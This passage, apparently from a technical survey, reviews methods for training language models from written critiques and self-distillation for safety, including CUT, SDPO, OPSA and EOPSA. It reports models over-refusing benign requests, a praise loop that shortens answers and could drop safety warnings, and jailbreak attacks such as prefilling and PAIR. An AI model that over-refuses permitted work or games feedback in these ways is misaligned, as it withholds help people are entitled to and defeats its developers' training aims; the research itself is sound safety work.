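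If the rationales were used, part of the problem was what GPT-4 was asked. It could honestly give the bleach answer a 5 for instruction-following, because the user asked for a stronger cleaner and got one. None of the four rated qualities is harmlessness, so a rationale can be accurate and still not mention the harm. A developer collecting judgments for safety would need to ask about harm explicitly, because the instruction to say "what is wrong" lets GPT-4 decide whether to mention it.

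The critiques have two drawbacks for CUT. The prompt forbade GPT-4 to state the reference answer, which encourages it to hint instead. "Check whether household chemicals react before recommending them" is a fair criticism of the bleach answer, but it points to the word "vinegar" much less clearly than a sentence naming that ingredient would. The critiques are also long, averaging 143 tokens, compared with 67 for the human-written Shepherd judgments that worked well with CUT.

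Cui and colleagues trained a model to write such critiques and give a sample of its output. The sample critique correctly notes that a hotel guest stayed 17 hours, not 13. It then calls the rest of the answer detailed and understandable, and recommends double-checking calculations, avoiding rushed decisions and practising. CUT could use the remark about the hours, but the general advice would fit almost any wrong answer.

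Some of the critiques in UltraFeedback are harsh. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found hundreds of examples in which a highly negative critique accompanied the top overall score of 10.

The new data may also contain very few approving judgments. In the notes to their released code, Xu and colleagues describe it as having "only negative judgments", although the prompt allowed GPT-4 to answer "perfect". So the gain could come from better critiques, fewer approved responses, or both.

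A cleaner test would have GPT-4 list the strengths and weaknesses of each response in one consistent style. Separate models could then be trained with CUT on the full text, the strengths alone, and the weaknesses alone. The detection rule gives good reason to expect training on strengths alone to work worst, but the size of the effect is unknown and can't be inferred from the re-annotation result.

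### The scores in the same dataset

Even when a dataset's comments don't suit CUT, its scores can suit other methods. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model partly on UltraFeedback's scores and used it to choose the best of 16 responses from their 13-billion-parameter chat model. This raised the chat model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 76.53% to 91.54% without training it further. According to *Helpful or Safe?*, a version of UltraFeedback that reduces the scores to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt is also widely used in DPO-style training.

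The mismatched examples that Argilla found would affect DPO and CUT very differently. The developers of Zephyr, an open chat model, had used the overall scores to choose preferred responses. A response with a damning critique and a mistaken score of 10 could be chosen as the preferred one, and DPO would then push the model towards it. Argilla trained its own model, Notus, on the average of the four separate ratings instead. CUT uses the text of the critique, so the mistaken score would not affect it. If Xu and colleagues used the overall scores in their DPO runs, the same errors would have worsened DPO's results and widened CUT's lead.

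### How much approval to keep

A capable model answers most ordinary requests acceptably, so judgments of its responses are mostly positive. Of 1,000 responses from Llama 2 Chat, 713 drew positive judgments. Xu and colleagues got the best results by keeping only a quarter of the positive examples. That leaves about 178 of them alongside the 287 others, and reduces their share of the training data from 71% to 38%. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 81.09 to 91.36 after four rounds of answering, judgment and training.

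Extra approval adds little here because the approved responses are the model's own. If a model trains on all the text it generates, the upward and downward pushes on each word's probability cancel on average, because the model already produces each word as often as it appears in that text. Training moves the model in a consistent direction only if the bad responses are left out. When 71% of responses pass, those responses are only slightly better than the model's usual output.

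Approved responses also contain faults that the judge missed. If one in twenty had such a fault, keeping all 713 would reinforce about 36 flawed answers, while keeping only a quarter would reinforce about nine.

Removing all positive examples can be much worse, however. On summarization, it lowered the score from 40.12 to 26.37. CUT worked without them on Shepherd, probably because a chat model can already answer general questions and mainly needs to stop making certain mistakes.

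In safety training, a model that can already decline a request or suggest a safer alternative may need only critiques. A pretrained model that has rarely produced such answers needs examples of them. Approved answers to harmless requests also help reduce over-refusal.

The figure of one quarter is specific to this model and these instructions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, ChatGLM-6B gave harmless responses to 95.3% of the dangerous requests. At that rate, 1,000 responses would yield 953 approvals and 47 criticisms. Keeping a quarter of the approvals would leave 238, still five sixths of the data. To match the balance that worked for Llama 2 Chat, a developer would have to keep only about 29. It is unclear whether that balance is right for safety data, because Xu and colleagues tuned it on general tasks.

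### Training on faults alone

Some researchers want feedback to consist mainly of fault-finding. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper by Cheng from March 2026, makes the fullest case for this view. Cheng argues that people's preferences depend on the user, the purpose and many qualities that trade off against each other, so no finite set of comparisons can specify them. It is easier to specify what people reject, because a factual error, a contradiction or a recipe for malware can be identified without ranking every possible answer. Each prohibition rules out some responses, and after enough of them, nearly any response the model might still give should be acceptable.

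Cheng also uses the argument to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. People comparing two responses sometimes prefer the more agreeable one to the more accurate one, and training on their choices strengthens this tendency. But critics can have the same bias. A user who believes that vinegar improves bleach may criticise a correct warning as condescending, and a method that lowers the probability of criticised words would make the model less likely to give that warning.

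The paper has no new experiments, and the results Cheng cites concern quite different things:

| Method or study | What it does | Result, as Cheng summarises it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Sample Reinforcement | Penalises wrong reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning | Matches standard reinforcement learning | Mathematics |
| A 2024 study of unlearning | Trains a model to stop producing unwanted text | Safety equal to reinforcement learning from human feedback, for 2% of the computation | Safety |
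| Constitutional AI | A model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles | Better than human feedback alone on harmlessness tests | Safety |
| Kahneman-Tversky Optimization | Uses single responses labelled desirable or undesirable | Matches DPO with much less data | General alignment |

Two of these are poor examples of learning from faults alone. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization also uses desirable responses, and Constitutional AI produces revised answers that show the model what to write instead. The unlearning result comes closest to testing the safety of purely negative training. It's encouraging, but equal safety doesn't show that the model stayed equally useful.

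The mathematics result seems to conflict with CUT's failure to converge when it penalised every token of a bad response. Negative Sample Reinforcement also penalises whole wrong answers, yet it works. The form of the penalty may explain this. Reinforcement learning normally penalises a response by lowering its log-probability directly, whereas unlikelihood training uses $-\log(1-p)$. The total push on the model's raw scores is very different for confident and unconfident tokens:

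| Training applied to a token | Size of push | "vinegar", $p = 0.40$ | "a", $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | $2(1-p)$, upwards | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Unlikelihood, before weighting | $2p$, downwards | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Lowering log-probability | $2(1-p)$, downwards | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Lowering the log-probability therefore mostly affects words for which the model had plausible alternatives and has little effect on grammar, so penalising a whole response this way is much less likely to destroy the model's ability to write sentences. The drawback is that the push doesn't weaken as a word becomes rare. It approaches its maximum of 2 as the word's probability nears zero, so repeated training on a fixed set of bad answers can keep distorting the model long after it has stopped giving them. If the model generates fresh answers for each round, training stops penalising words it no longer uses.

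Negative training also relies on the model to produce a good replacement. Cheng accepts this and quotes the explanation for Negative Sample Reinforcement, that probability removed from penalized outputs moves to alternatives already plausible under the model. In mathematics, a model that sometimes solves a problem has the right answer among those alternatives, and a program can check each attempt.

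The alternatives to the unsafe bleach answer may include another hazard. Suppose that after "mix bleach with" the model gives "vinegar" a probability of 0.40, "water" 0.36, "ammonia" 0.12 and everything else 0.12. Training reduces "vinegar" to 0.04, and the other words share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities. "Water" rises to about 0.58, as intended, but "ammonia" also rises, from 0.12 to about 0.19, and mixing bleach with ammonia also produces toxic gas. A single round of training on a fixed dataset would miss this, though another round of answers and critiques could catch it.

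Prohibitions also depend on context more than the argument allows. "Never mix bleach with vinegar" contains nearly the same words as the dangerous answer, so a rule against mentioning the mixture would also forbid the warning. A model that refuses every request breaks no prohibition unless one covers refusal. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions, and proposes using negative constraints for safety, facts and logic and preference learning for the rest. This is a much more modest position than abandoning positive examples, and the summarization result supports it.

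### Learning from praise and criticism alike

The opposite approach keeps every judgment, whether praise or criticism. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the hindsight loss to train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. At test time, the developer puts praise in the prompt, and the model should produce a response that deserves it.

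In the ideal case, the trained model follows

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $c$ is the feedback and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a judge gives this feedback to response $y$. The formula also shows when praise is informative.

Suppose the original model recommends vinegar 40% of the time and water 60% of the time. A knowledgeable judge writes "safe and effective" about 2% of the vinegar answers and 50% of the water answers. When the model is asked for a response that earns this praise, vinegar has a weight of 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 and water has a weight of 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, so the share of vinegar answers falls to 2.6%. But if the judge writes "clear, brief and practical" about half of the answers of each kind, the weights are 0.20 and 0.30, and vinegar stays at 40%. Praise helps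 only to the extent that unsafe answers receive it less often than safe ones. A rater who doesn't know that the mixture is dangerous, like most of the adults in the cleaning survey, would call both answers safe.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on reasoning, with Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model and GPT-5-nano as the judge. The model wrote eight solutions to each maths problem. They kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and took one of each. After training the model on feedback for these solutions, they ran further rounds in which the model generated solutions aimed at praise, received new feedback, and trained on each solution together with that feedback, so that bad solutions became examples of what earns criticism.

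| Training | Maths average (%) | General reasoning average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Likelihood training on correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, fixed data | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Reinforcement learning from scores | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers, then reinforcement learning | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, with further rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On fixed data, keeping the criticised answers was slightly worse than discarding them. The further rounds produced most of the gain in maths (9.9 of 11.7 points) and just under half the gain in general reasoning (4.3 of 9.1). They also brought the method roughly level with the best results from scores. These results are good evidence that mixed feedback can work without being reduced to a number, but they don't show that the praise added anything scores would not have provided.

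The method worked fairly well even with vague feedback. In a separate set of runs, Luo and colleagues compared feedback in the style of a professional reviewer with casual remarks in the style of an ordinary user, such as "That looks right to me". The reviewer style gave a maths average of 35.3% and the user style 32.8%, both well above the original 27.0%. Training the model to write the critiques, using the same coarse feedback, reduced the average to 9.1%. Chen and colleagues successfully used that kind of training on harmful answers, but their critiques explained the harm.

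Praise can reinforce the wrong quality. When the requested feedback included compliments on concise answers, the model wrote shorter solutions, received more compliments on their length, and wrote even shorter ones, while training grew unstable. Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing all length-related feedback from the requests, which would have excluded praise such as "clear, brief and practical." In a safety setting, the same loop could plausibly strip out warnings, because an answer about bleach is shorter without the sentence about chlorine gas.

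Training a model to condition on feedback also leaves it able to produce the bad behaviour. On one maths test, the trained model scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% before training. This is harmless in maths and shows that the model has learned what the feedback means. But if the training data included dangerous answers and critiques describing the danger, a user who could write in the feedback field might be able to request those answers. Luo and colleagues didn't test this. CUT carries some of the same risk because it also trains on bad responses with the critique in the prompt, but it penalises the flagged tokens when no critique is present.

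### Praise attached to particular words

Positive feedback is more useful for repair when it shows what to keep. *Text2Grad* (2025) had a model annotate UltraFeedback responses with a short critique and two lists of phrases, one for strengths and one for weaknesses. Every phrase had to be an exact quotation from the response. On the bleach answer, a good annotator would list "open a window" as a strength and "vinegar" as a weakness, so the praise would apply only to the safe advice. An annotator who missed the danger might still quote the whole recipe as a strength, so tying praise to specific phrases reduces the harm from an annotator's ignorance but doesn't eliminate it.

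Another option is to sort feedback by what it requires. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each user message into separate points and compare each point with the original request. A point is a required fix if every fully valid response must satisfy it, and an optional refinement if only some valid responses do. A point that names no usable property of the response, or that conflicts with the request, provides no training target.

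Under this rule, "Don't combine bleach with vinegar" is a required fix, because no valid cleaning advice can ignore it. "Put it in a spray bottle" is an optional refinement, and "thanks, that's great" gives the model nothing to learn from. "I like that it's brief" is praise, but it counts as an optional refinement because it refers to a real property of the answer. Li and colleagues train the model's default behaviour only on required fixes and use a separate component to decide when a refinement applies. Praise for brevity could then shape some later answers without becoming a general instruction to leave things out.

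## Using the model's own reaction to feedback as a token-by-token guide

A model can often correct its answer after reading a critique, even if it would repeat the mistake without one. Several methods from 2026 use this difference as a training signal. They take an answer the model has already written and score it twice, with and without extra information, such as feedback, in the prompt. They then train the model to move its predictions without the information towards its predictions with it. The model with the extra information is the self-teacher, and the same model without it is the student.

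### How a self-teacher works

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) for tasks such as programming, where a failed attempt produces an error message. The model, acting as the student, writes several answers to a question, and a checker runs them. For a failed answer, SDPO can build a new prompt from the question, the error message, a correct solution if another attempt succeeded, and an instruction to solve the original question correctly. It puts the failed answer after this prompt and records the probabilities that the same model, now acting as the self-teacher, gives at every position. This adds little computation because the self-teacher doesn't write anything new.

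Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of predictions. The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and large when $p$ gives a high probability to tokens that have a very low probability under $q$. The SDPO loss adds up this divergence over the positions in the answer:

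$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \text{stopgrad}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $f$ the feedback. The stopgrad operator keeps the self-teacher's predictions fixed during each update. Otherwise training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

For a single token $v$, the signal is the log-ratio

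$$r_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is negative if the feedback makes the token less likely and positive if it makes the token more likely.

Suppose the feedback on the bleach answer is the critique about chlorine gas. The table shows candidates for the token after "mix bleach with". The probabilities are invented, and all other possible tokens are grouped as one. The last column shows how the loss would change each token's raw score in the first update.

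| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Log-ratio | Push on raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vinegar" | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.0 | −0.71 |
| "water" | 0.36 | 0.90 | +0.9 | +0.77 |
| "ammonia" | 0.12 | 0.01 | −2.5 | −0.15 |
| everything else | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.5 | +0.08 |

The probability of "vinegar" falls from 0.40 to 0.02, so its log-ratio is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. The KL divergence at this position is about 1.23.

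The critique makes "vinegar" less likely here because the model is prompted for a correct answer. The same critique makes it more likely in CUT, which prompts the model for a response that fits the critique.

The self-teacher's distribution also provides a replacement for the unsafe word, which CUT does not. Training on it lowers the probability of "ammonia" as well as "vinegar", provided the model has learned that ammonia is dangerous with bleach. Faults that the feedback misses also do less damage, because SDPO has almost no effect where the model's predictions with and without the feedback agree. If the feedback were "clear, brief and practical", the fault would remain, but SDPO wouldn't strengthen it as CUT does.

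A model can sometimes find a fault from very short feedback. Hübotter and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. Its answer is correct, but the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model's predictions change at the few tokens that set the end of the range and stay about the same elsewhere. The feedback doesn't contain the corrected code or quote the part to change.

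### Which feedback helps on coding problems

In their main test, Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on 131 contest programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how the answer's score compares with the average for its group. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO.

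SDPO's advantage over GRPO could come from the extra information in the feedback or from the separate signal for each token. To test this, the researchers averaged SDPO's log-ratios over each answer, so that every token in it received the same credit, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, but the token-by-token version did better, so both the extra information and the separate signals contributed.

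They also varied the self-teacher's input. The correct solutions in this test came from the student's own successful attempts, not from a stronger model.

| Extra information | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Self-teacher got the same output as the failed attempt | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| Model's own correct solution | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
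| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

Error output is the closest of these to a critique because it describes what went wrong, while a correct solution only shows a good answer. Using both beat using the better one alone by 5.7 points, partly because error output is available even for problems the student has never solved. Error output alone did no better than GRPO had in the main comparison, although the GRPO run was longer (80 training steps, compared with 60).

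Adding the failed attempt to the prompt made results worse. The self-teacher tended to repeat that attempt, producing the same output 30% of the time, and the student explored fewer alternatives. A safety critique that quotes the dangerous sentence could plausibly have a similar effect, because a self-teacher that copied words from the critique would make "vinegar" more likely.

A self-teacher can be useful even when it can't solve the problem. In a separate test on very hard questions, Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one question at a time, using only the feedback on its failed attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training. The self-teacher's initial accuracy was zero on most of these questions. Recognising a wrong step seems to be easier than writing a whole correct answer, which is encouraging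 for critiques of long responses.

Training the student to imitate the self-teacher's successful written answers, which is close to imitation learning from language feedback, worked less well than SDPO. The student's accuracy reached 42.7%, about six points lower, even though this approach generated twice as many answers. The student also lost slightly more of its earlier abilities. Its average score on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 43.5 before training to 41.4, compared with 42.4 after SDPO.

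### Weak models and misplaced credit

A self-teacher needs to understand the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models but slight for the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model. In an older family of models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Combining the SDPO and GRPO signals helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model, because the overall score is reliable even if the model misreads the error message. The same combination slightly reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Current frontier models read feedback far better than any of these, so this limit matters mainly to developers of small models. False critiques are a problem for models of any size, because a model that follows feedback well will also follow bad feedback.

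The self-teacher also has to stay stable while the student changes. When the two shared the same constantly updated parameters, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. With a frozen self-teacher, the student reached 48.8%, and slowly updated self-teachers did a little better.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that a small step to reduce this KL divergence can lower the student's expected reward, even when the self-teacher is clearly better on average. Their example has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The teacher favours the best answer but gives the second-best much less probability than the student does. The update takes so much probability away from the second-best answer that some of it goes to the worst one.

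The bleach table contains a mild case of this. The self-teacher gives "everything else" a lower probability than the student does, yet the first update raises the student's probability for it. This happens because the update raises any token whose log-ratio is above the student's average. That average is −1.23 here, and the log-ratio for "everything else" is −0.5. If that group included another acid, such as lemon juice, the first update could make that acid more likely. Further updates towards the same self-teacher would eventually lower the group's probability to 0.07, so the danger is greatest when training is short or the self-teacher keeps changing.

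Agrawal and colleagues also object to how SDPO assigns credit. A token affects the gap between student and self-teacher at its own position, and it also affects later gaps by changing what the student writes next. SDPO's update ignores this later effect. In a two-step problem built to show the difference, the update that ignores it settles on an average reward of 1/3, while the full update, which includes it, reaches 2/5.

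For the bleach answer, a developer probably wants local credit. The words "mix bleach with" can continue safely, so there is little reason to discourage them just because "vinegar" came next. But if the answer to a request for a burglary plan opens with "Sure, here's how", that opening makes hundreds of harmful tokens likely, and the local update at "Sure" doesn't account for them. Agrawal and colleagues propose a loss that measures the gap from the teacher's side and passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens. It outperformed SDPO on scientific reasoning, coding and mathematics, but they didn't test it on harmful requests.

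The log-ratio can also reward tokens that have little to do with the question. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, show that, if the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with a single joint probability distribution, the log-ratio equals

$$r_t(y_t) = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(f \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

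A token gets credit for making the feedback easier to predict. The credits for all tokens in the response sum to the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback, which measures how much more likely the feedback becomes once the response is known.

A token can earn this credit without being relevant. In one coding example, the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues check for this by replacing the question with an unrelated one while keeping the same response and feedback. If the self-teacher still gives a token a high probability, the token is generic, and they reduce its reward. This correction improved overall results on coding, science and tool use.

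This problem seems especially likely in safety training, because some cautious phrases suit almost any critique of a dangerous answer. A self-teacher given a critique about chlorine gas may raise the probability of "please consult a professional" as well as "water". The student could then learn to add the phrase everywhere while still recommending vinegar.

### A general safety instruction in place of a critique

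Most safety work with self-teachers doesn't use critiques of individual responses. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead give the self-teacher a general instruction. They assume the model can already refuse harmful requests and only needs to do so more reliably. In their method, OPSA, the student answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, with the instruction added to its prompt, supplies the target probabilities for each token of the answer.

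OPSA has one instruction for harmful prompts and another for benign ones, so the training data must label each prompt as harmful or benign. The harmful-prompt instruction includes the line "Your only allowed action is to refuse" and also forbids a safer or educational version of the requested content. The benign-prompt instruction tells the model to answer helpfully and directly, and forbids refusals and safety disclaimers. Without the benign-prompt instruction, the student could reduce harm by refusing everything.

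OPSA corrects harmful responses to harmful requests, so it doesn't suit the bleach answer, which is a dangerous response to a benign request for a stronger household cleaner. Because the request is benign, the self-teacher would receive the instruction to be helpful without adding disclaimers. That instruction wouldn't make "vinegar" less likely, and it might discourage a useful warning.

Fu and colleagues chose the harmful-prompt instruction by its teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. If a model answers 80 of 100 requests unsafely, and the instruction makes 60 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 60%. Measuring the flip rate requires no training, so a developer can compare many instructions with little compute. The rate is less useful for comparing models, because a model that is already safe on most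 requests has few unsafe answers for the instruction to change.

They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions that varied in strength, length, framing, level of detail and style of refusal. They then trained three small models with each of three instructions, chosen to have low, medium and high flip rates. Each cell in the table lists the results in that order.

| Model | Flip rate (%) | Harmful responses on HarmBench (%) | Over-refusal, average of two tests (%) |
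|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11, 71, 78 | 73, 11, 5 | 3, 17, 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19, 58, 66 | 42, 16, 9 | 1, 6, 11 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9, 35, 54 | 76, 40, 35 | 3, 12, 13 |

In all three models, a higher flip rate went with less harm after training, with a perfect rank correlation. But each correlation rests on only three points, which would line up this way by chance one time in six. Agreement across three models is more convincing, but all of them used the same three instructions. The weakest instruction is a single sentence, while the strongest lists several forbidden ways of partly complying, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the flip rate from that of the instruction's length or detail.

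In every model Fu and colleagues tested, both stronger instructions led to several times as much over-refusal as the weakest one, so their figures don't support their conclusion that over-refusal didn't rise with the flip rate. The rates varied a lot with the mix of harmful and benign training prompts, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. A developer who chose an instruction by flip rate alone could easily end up with a model that refuses too much. An obvious addition would be a similar test on benign requests that counts how many answers the instruction turns into refusals.

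OPSA still did better overall than ThinkSafe, which has the model write refusals under a safety instruction and then trains it to imitate them. In Fu and colleagues' comparison across five models, OPSA's average rate of harmful responses was 4.7 points lower, its over-refusal 2.9 points lower and its reasoning score 3.0 points higher. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception on over-refusal. It refused 11.9% of benign requests after OPSA and 4.6% after ThinkSafe, although its rate of harmful responses was 3.9% after OPSA and 13.8% after ThinkSafe.

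The results against attacks fit the idea that OPSA mainly changes how responses begin. OPSA beat ThinkSafe on all five models against prefilling, an attack that forces the model to start with a few words of compliance, and reduced the attack's success rate to zero on two models. It did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its request until one version works.

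### Which tokens carry the safety signal

The gap between student and self-teacher varies greatly from token to token. In the analysis by Fu and colleagues, it was largest in the first 10 tokens of a response to a harmful request and declined after about 30. Words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", had especially large gaps. By contrast, training that imitates a complete refusal gives every token equal weight.

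Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EOPSA* that about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL divergence. They classed 71% of these high-divergence tokens as irrelevant to safety, and the irrelevant tokens carried just over half of the group's divergence. Much of the self-teacher's signal therefore concerned punctuation, grammar and wording. Instructing a model to give a brief refusal changes its style as well as its willingness to help, and the student learns both changes.

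Their method, also called EOPSA, trains only on tokens where the change appears to concern safety. At each position it compares the most likely next token for the student with the most likely one for the self-teacher. It keeps three kinds of change:

- a turn away from compliance, such as "The" becoming "But"
- a move from doing the task to examining it, such as "make" becoming "check"
- a change involving explicit words about harm or refusal, such as "illegal".

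Before training, a language model sorts examples of these changes and produces word lists for each model family. EOPSA then only looks up the words during training.

On Qwen3-1.7B, this left an average of 7.4 tokens per response to train on, compared with 654 for ordinary self-distillation. Liu and colleagues say EOPSA trains on about 2% of generated tokens. Training raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 54.4% to 91.2%, compared with 83.5% for ordinary self-distillation and 88.7% for OPSA. Reasoning scores also held up better, at 61.7, compared with 60.5 for ordinary self-distillation and 59.9 for OPSA. EOPSA had a higher average safety score than OPSA on the other models too, but it didn't do better on every test. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 14.6% of benign requests after EOPSA training, compared with 12.6% after OPSA.

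Relevant and irrelevant tokens are harder to separate than those results suggest. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on one category of token at a time. Training only on grammatical words and punctuation raised its safety score from 54.4% to 75.6%, and training only on positions where both predictions had the same most likely token raised it to 79.3%. A position can matter for safety even if the most likely word there is "the", because training may also change the probabilities of less likely words at that position and everything the model writes afterwards. The most useful category was tokens that mark a move towards examining the task. Training on these raised the score to 89.3%, with an average of less than one trained token per response. So the word lists seem to pick out tokens with an unusually strong signal, but not all the tokens that have one.

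The lists are also specific to refusal. In the bleach answer, the important change is from "vinegar" to "water", and neither word obviously belongs in a general list about harm. EOPSA would probably class this change as a task-specific substitution and leave it out of training. Unlike the lists, a critique of the response could identify which substitution matters.

### Long unsafe openings

The self-teacher scores text that the student has already begun, which is a problem when the student has written several unsafe paragraphs. Liu and colleagues measured this problem with the teacher rescue rate. The student writes the first part of a response to a harmful request, the self-teacher, with the refusal instruction in its prompt, continues it, and a judge decides whether the whole text is safe. Early in training, the rescue rate fell sharply as the student's part grew longer.

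This happens because the self-teacher bases each prediction on both its instruction and the response so far. The instruction can still dominate after five words of a burglary plan, but after 500 words, most of the context points to another step, and text that abandons such a plan halfway is probably rare in the model's training data. The self-teacher may then give the next harmful step nearly the same probability as the student does, so the log-ratio is close to zero where correction is needed. The remaining signal is more likely to reflect style. Even a successful correction at that point leaves the earlier harmful text in the response.

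EOPSA therefore limits how much the student writes during training. It uses the longest of three lengths (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which the self-teacher still rescues at least 75% of responses. The limit began at 128 tokens and reached 1,024 by step 50, once the student's openings had become safer. In a test without the word lists, this schedule produced a safety score of 86.1%, compared with 80.3%, 84.2%, 85.1% and 82.8% for fixed limits of 32, 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens.

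Training on only the start of a response can't correct a fault that appears late. A long, otherwise sensible cleaning guide might recommend mixing vinegar and bleach in its final paragraph, and training on the first 128 tokens would miss it. The weakening is probably less severe here, because the earlier text is safe and doesn't commit the model to a dangerous ending. A critique that names the late fault should also give the self-teacher a clearer target than an instruction to refuse. SDPO's success with error messages about particular lines of code makes this plausible, although none of these studies measured a rescue rate for critiques.

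### Written policies and steered models

Developers often have a written safety policy before they have examples of good and bad responses. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy in the self-teacher's prompt. A stronger model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The student answers these requests and learns from the self-teacher's reaction to its answers.

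Many of these requests turn out to be of little use because the student already handles them safely. To find better ones, Wu and colleagues generate one response with the policy and one without, then compare how likely each is under the student. If $\bar\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to response $y$, the score is

$$s = \bar\ell(y_{\text{without policy}}) - \bar\ell(y_{\text{with policy}})$$

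A high score means that the policy leads to a response the student would be unlikely to write on its own. With the same amount of training, choosing the highest-scoring requests instead of random ones raised the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 74.1% to 87.6% on one test and from 72.0% to 84.2% on another.

Training also worked better than leaving the policy in the prompt. On four safety tests, the average attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 31.5% originally, 19.3% with the policy in its prompt, and 7.0% after training, with no policy in the prompt. The trained model also fully answered 88.8% of harmless requests that sound unsafe, compared with 85.2% for the prompted model. The self-teacher in this method is a slowly updated average of the student, so it improves during training. This may explain why the student outperformed the original model with the policy in its prompt.

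A self-teacher does not need to read any extra text. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding this direction to the activations produces a teacher that refuses every request, including harmless ones. To keep the student from fully copying that behaviour, *SafeSteer* restricts the loss to 50 vocabulary tokens that the added direction makes much more likely, and trains only on harmful prompts.

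With only 100 such prompts, the average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, while general ability stayed about the same. On Llama-3-8B it barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.5%. This approach doesn't need a model that interprets instructions well, but the teacher has no information about the particular response, so training can make "cannot" more likely but can't teach the model to replace vinegar with water.

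### General instructions and response-specific critiques

None of these safety studies tests whether a critique of the student's response is better than a general instruction. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison. It trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes both images and text, with two kinds of self-teacher. One was given a written set of safety principles (a constitution), and the other was given a reference answer to the specific prompt.

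Training with the constitution produced a safer model than training with the reference answer on all six benchmarks. On BeaverTails-V, for example, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on safety 64.5% of the time with the constitution and 44.7% with the reference answer, where 50% means no change. Training with the reference answer made the model less safe on four of the six benchmarks, so extra information about a particular prompt does not guarantee any gain.

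However, a reference answer shows one acceptable response but doesn't identify what was wrong with the student's, as a critique would. The student's response can differ from it in length and wording as well as in safety. The reference answers also came from existing datasets, and some may not have been especially safe. The result is a reason for caution about giving self-teachers a single target answer, but it doesn't show whether critiques are useful.

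The constitution also made the trained model much less helpful. On the same benchmark, judges preferred its answers for helpfulness only 25% of the time. When asked how circus elephants are trained, the original model described the techniques and explained why they are abusive, while the trained model said it couldn't help. Wen and colleagues found that the constitution made the self-teacher brief and over-cautious, and that training passed this on to the student.

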